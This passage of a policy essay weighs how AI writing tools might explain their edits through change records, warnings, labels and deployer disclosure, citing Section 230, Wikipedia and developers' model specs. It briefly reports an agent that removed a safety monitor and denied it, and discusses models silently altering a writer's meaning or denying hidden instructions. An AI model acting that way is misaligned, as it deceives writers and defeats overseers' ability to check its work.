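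American law on liability for harmful content also distinguishes between correcting a text and changing its meaning. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users write. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a site keeps this protection if it corrects a user's spelling. But the site would lose it if it deleted "not" from a statement that someone "did not steal the artwork", which would turn a harmless message into a libel. The person falsely accused of theft could sue the site, but the site would not have to tell the writer why it had deleted the word.

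## Forms a duty to give reasons could take

Existing laws seldom entitle a writer to an explanation of an AI edit, so a duty to explain would have to come from new legislation, an industry code or the companies' own promises. The table compares five designs for what companies would have to provide, and a company could combine them.

| Design | What the writer gets | Ground it serves best | Main cost | Likely failure | Needs faithful self-explanations? |
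|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change record for every edit | The exact words that changed | Contestability | Reading time | Becomes unreadable after a full rewrite | No |
| Warning about meaning or stance | The sentences most worth checking | Correcting errors | False alarms | Misses whatever the editing model misread | No |
| Reasons on request | A justification, a cause or both | Contestability and respect for the writer | Storing drafts and instructions | Writers who miss a change don't ask about it | Only for causes the company can't trace itself |
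| Standard categories | A label such as "spelling" or "strength of claim" | Treating like cases alike | Designing and checking the labels | Every edit becomes "clarity" | No, if the labels describe the change |
| Disclosure by the deployer | The instructions and interests behind the edits | Legitimacy and loyalty | Lost confidentiality | The statement is true but too vague to use | No |

### Change records and warnings

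A change record is most reliable if the tool can't edit without creating one. In InkSync, an experimental editor from Laban and colleagues, the model had to submit each edit as an entry containing the original words, the replacement and a flag for new information. The software discarded any edit if the words listed as original did not appear in the draft.

An important change can be hard to find in a complete record. A program can list every change to the code in a new version of some software, but many developers prefer to give users a changelog in which somebody has picked out the notable ones. An editing tool could likewise list altered claims, names and numbers first, and reduce thirty comma corrections to one line.

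A second model could automatically compare the original with the edited version and warn the writer about any sentence that now commits them to something different. The comparison wouldn't rely on the first model's explanation of the edit, so an unfaithful explanation wouldn't affect it. The warning has to identify the sentence, because the general warning in the British experiment had no reliable effect on writers.

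False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the second model catches 80% of the edits that distort the meaning and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 5% of edits distort the meaning, 1,000 edits produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 30% of the warnings are right. If only 0.5% do, the same number of edits produces 4 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Most writers would soon stop reading the warnings. Far more false alarms could be acceptable in a tool for court filings than in one for chat messages.

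Warnings about invented facts may justify interrupting users more often than warnings about tone do. When Laban and colleagues checked 200 documents from their first experiment, 12% contained major factual errors and 28% contained minor ones. Those documents date from 2023, and current models may well do better.

### Reasons on request

A tool could put a "Why?" button beside each edit. Two buttons might work better, because "why" is ambiguous. Users could click one to ask whether the change is right, and a model could answer with a grammar rule or a link to a study. They could click the other to ask what caused the change, and the company should answer from its records where it can and admit when they don't show the cause.

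Showing reasons only when a writer clicks for them would add little reading time, because only curious or suspicious writers would click. But the company would have to keep the original draft, the instructions in force and the version of the model. Drafts can contain medical histories and legal secrets, so keeping them creates a privacy risk for every writer, even though few would ask for reasons. Storing the draft on the writer's own device would reduce that risk.

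The design serves writers who want an explanation but do not intend to reject the edit. Writers who overlook the edit do not benefit unless a warning alerts them to it.

### Edit summaries on Wikipedia

Wikipedia asks its volunteer editors to describe each change in a short edit summary. Regular editors use abbreviations, such as "ce" for copyediting and "rv" for reverting someone else's change. Each article's public history page shows the summaries beside links to the exact changes. Editors can't rewrite a summary after saving the edit, so they can't substitute a better reason later.

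A two-letter edit summary contains almost no argument, but it is useful because other people can compare it with the edit. If an editor writes "typo" and deletes a paragraph about a politician's conviction, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the summary is false, restore the paragraph and check the editor's other changes.

An AI tool could label its edits in the same way, but no volunteers check a private draft. The EU's database of moderation decisions also showed that companies will use a vague category if one is available. A list of labels for editing tools should therefore leave out "clarity" and "improvement" and describe the effect on the text: spelling, grammar, tone, strength of claim, added fact, deleted content, changed position.

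Labels like these don't depend on the model's self-knowledge, because another program or person can check them by comparing the original text with the altered version. Nobody could confirm a label such as "requested by sponsor" that way. A company can also count the checkable labels to find patterns to investigate, such as "strength of claim" appearing twice as often on letters criticizing a product as on matched letters praising it.

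### Disclosing instructions and interests

Under deployer disclosure, the deployer would identify who wrote the tool's instructions and tell writers which of those instructions can affect meaning and who benefits. This disclosure serves the grounds of legitimacy and loyalty better than any note about a single edit, and the deployer has to write it only once.

Companies will object that competitors could copy their instructions, or that spammers could use the exact wording of a filter to get around it. A deployer can often meet this objection by describing the effect of its instructions instead of quoting them, for example "This tool weakens medical claims that have no source." The effect may also be more informative than the wording, as it was with X's guideline for Grok. Deployers have to run tests to find out the effect, so this disclosure takes little extra work only for those that already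 run them.

Interests are harder to disclose than instructions. Neighbors for Strong Communities keeps its donors secret, so even if it published all its instructions to the tool, letter writers still couldn't tell whose money paid for it.

Disclosures also go out of date. Abiri recommends public logs of each version of a system's rules, with advance notice of important changes and a short statement of the reasons for them. A longtime user of a tool would then learn beforehand that it will start softening medical claims in March.

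### Reason letters and a second look

Abiri's full proposal goes well beyond these designs because it concerns AI systems that govern people. After a decision with significant consequences, the person affected would get a plain-language letter connecting the facts to factors listed in a public rulebook and explaining how the company balanced competing values. They could then ask for what Abiri calls a "credible second look" by an appeal unit separate from the original decision makers, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above that unit. Deadlines would be short and public, silence would not count as a refusal, and reviewers would have guaranteed access to the records. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result.

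Nearly all of this would have to be simpler for a low-stakes edit. A label could replace the letter. The writer can review the edit personally and reverse it with the undo button, without a deadline or a tribunal. The company could publish how often writers reverse each category of edit instead of a register of appeals. The rulebook needs the least change, because one page can serve millions of users.

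Abiri allows for differences in stakes and would reserve publicly written rules for systems that meaningfully affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes. But that threshold applies to whole systems, and the same Rewrite button can move a comma in one edit and reverse a conclusion in the next. An editing tool therefore also needs a threshold for each edit.

The fuller procedure makes sense again when the writer can't undo the change. If a platform has published an altered version, or a housing office's form has submitted one, the writer needs a person who can correct what readers see. Three sentences of explanation would usually be enough, provided that person can see the original text.

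### Who should check the reasons

People seem to give better reasons when they expect somebody to review them, so each design also needs a reviewer.

Only the writer knows what the text was supposed to mean, so the writer is the best judge of whether an edit distorted it. But writers miss things, and some don't know the language they are writing in well enough to judge an edit. A writer also sees only one text, so can't tell whether the tool edits opponents' letters more gently.

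A second model can check every edit within seconds. It should compare the original and edited versions before seeing the first model's reason, since a persuasive reason might influence its verdict. Agreement between the two models is weak evidence if they share a bias, and most models in the social media experiments leaned the same way on most topics. A company could test the checking model on edits that people have already found to be distorted.

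Auditors can look across many users. If one edit in 200 reverses the writer's position, a writer who receives ten edits has about a 5% chance of getting a reversal, while an auditor who examines a random sample of 600 edits has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Auditors can also test the tool on invented letters, which avoids reading anyone's private drafts. The larger problem is keeping auditors independent. Abiri cites research on Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The research found that the board had improved transparency, but that relying on Meta could limit its independence and its access to data. An auditor whom the toolmaker hires and can dismiss would be in a similar position.

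Regulators can demand to see instructions that a deployer refuses to show anyone else, but they are a poor choice for judging individual edits, particularly to political writing. A government office that ruled on whether an edited letter about a merger had kept its proper meaning would gain power over speech. A regulator could more safely check that the deployer had run its tests and that its disclosures matched its instructions.

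### What developers already promise

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has unusually specific rules about editing (OpenAI, 2025). A model that is transforming a text should not change anything it wasn't asked to change, but in a chat it may alert the user that another change seems warranted. For example, if a user asks for type labels in code that contains a likely bug, the model should add the labels and point out the bug without fixing it.

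If the request comes from software that needs only the finished code, however, the model should leave the bug in place without comment. This exception matters for writing tools because a Rewrite button usually needs only the rewritten text. A model could follow the rule perfectly and never warn a writer, unless the deployer had provided a way to show warnings.

The 2025 version also asks models to be forthright about any action a reasonable user might find surprising, and to offer a detailed audit trail on request when there are many side effects. Developers can override this with an explicit instruction. They can also have a model argue for one side of a controversy without the user knowing, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deliberate deception.

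Under OpenAI's rules, a model should generally refuse to discuss confidential instructions. But in one example, OpenAI approves of a model answering "NO" to a user who is probing for a secret instruction, and labels that answer a lie. OpenAI expects such questioning to be extremely rare. Still, a writer who asked whether the model had a hidden instruction to favor a merger couldn't be sure that "no" was true.

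The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, its doubts and its own actions. This requirement clearly covers reporting an edit, but less clearly covers explaining why the model made it.

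In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared versions of the document and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may suggest that a user will regret an angry email, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, an editing tool could question "that idiot the minister" but not silently delete the insult. OpenAI also now lets users and developers override its rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

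In 2025, OpenAI promised more broadly that people using ChatGPT and its other consumer products should have transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behavior. Mowshowitz reports that the "red line" principles, which include this promise, have not changed. OpenAI only encourages companies that build their own products on its models to do the same, so the promise may not cover someone using an advocacy group's letter tool.

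Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining why Claude should behave in certain ways. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character might well stop a model from reversing what a letter says, but an outsider can test an edit more easily against a rule than against a virtue.

Guideline 11 of Microsoft's advice for designers is "Make clear why the system did what it did." Microsoft's page *Grammarly* illustrates the guideline with a 2020 image of the writing assistant, which it commends for explaining its behavior while letting users preview improvements. A preview is useful for showing how accepting an edit would change the text, but it doesn't show what caused the suggestion. The guideline is also design advice, not a commitment to users of Microsoft's own products.

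Models' behavior falls short of these policies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin adds that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives its later GPT-5 models overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s, but readers can't tell from an overall score how often a model makes changes nobody requested.

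The students' essays about self-driving cars are better evidence on that point, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic made other changes when told to correct only grammar. *SpecEval* (2025) addresses how to measure, in general, whether models follow their developers' published rules. A simple test for OpenAI's editing rule could be to request one type of correction in each of a thousand texts and count the other changes.

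### An email, a leaflet and a letter

The table applies the five designs to three texts.

| Design | Email: "the files is attached" becomes "are attached" | Medical leaflet: "causes liver damage" becomes "may cause" | Merger letter: opposition becomes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change record | Enough by itself | Shows the edit, but not whether the evidence supports it | Little help, because almost every word is new |
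| Warning | Unnecessary | "This weakens a safety warning" | "You opposed the merger, but this letter supports it" |
| Reason on request | "The subject is plural" | The study behind the edit | The instruction behind the ending, if there was one |
| Category | Grammar | Strength of claim | Changed position |
| Deployer disclosure | A general page about style | The rule on medical claims and who wanted it | The campaign's aim, before the user starts typing |

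The email needs almost nothing. A writer who doesn't know the rule might click for the reason, and everybody else can ignore it.

The leaflet needs more than a reason on request, because the patients who rely on it never see the tool. If a hospital pharmacist wrote the leaflet, the tool should hold its change from "causes" to "may cause" until the pharmacist accepts it, and should show the study without being asked. The pharmacist can then decide whether the evidence supports "causes". The pharmacist should also know if the drug's manufacturer supplied the tool. In that case, "may cause" could still be right, but the pharmacist would have good reason to check whether the tool had softened the other warnings.

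A tool that can display "You opposed the merger, but this letter supports it" has enough information to stop before writing the merger letter. When it detects a changed position, it should therefore ask the writer rather than add a "Changed position" label to a finished draft. The campaign would have little incentive to add this check, since it wanted letters in favor of the merger. The model's provider could build it in, or a law could require it for tools used to write to public officials.

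### The case for no duty

An opponent of any duty could object that a student who releases a free grammar checker can't afford the auditors and records that a large company can, and might withdraw it. Explanations also clutter the screen, and people who see too many will dismiss the important one unread. These objections seem decisive against compulsory reasons in the email case. They have less force against a change record, which ordinary software can produce, or a one-sentence disclosure on an advocacy site.

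Competition is another argument for leaving companies alone. OpenAI uses a version of it in the 2025 Spec to justify giving developers wide freedom, on the theory that companies that restrict their users too much will lose out to rivals. Competition sometimes improves tools. Without any law requiring it, LinkedIn replaced its post enhancer with a proofreader after complaints about AI slop became common.

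But competition rewards qualities that customers notice and want. The British writers often preferred paragraphs that made them seem more extreme, so a tool that distorted their views could win customers from one that didn't. Campaigns usually pay for advocacy software, so a vendor that insisted on preserving each member's opinion might lose business to one that kept every letter on message. Disclosure would help competition, because writers can't choose a tool that represents their views more faithfully without knowing which tools do.

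The most serious objection is that companies would comply by giving empty reasons, which could be worse than giving none. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organization publishes rules and explanations that constrain nothing. Abiri also cites a study in China in which the outward forms of legality made people see policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate, although there were no guaranteed rights or independent courts. An empty reason beside every edit could similarly make a biased tool look principled.

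Supporters of a duty can reply that this argues for requiring things outsiders can check: the two versions of the text, a label that matches the change, the deployer's instructions, and results on matched letters. A company can falsify these too, but an auditor could expose a specific false statement, whereas a reason like "improved clarity" can hardly ever be proved false. The reply works only if somebody pays for the checking. If nobody will, requiring written reasons is probably a mistake, and companies should spend the money on a better change record.
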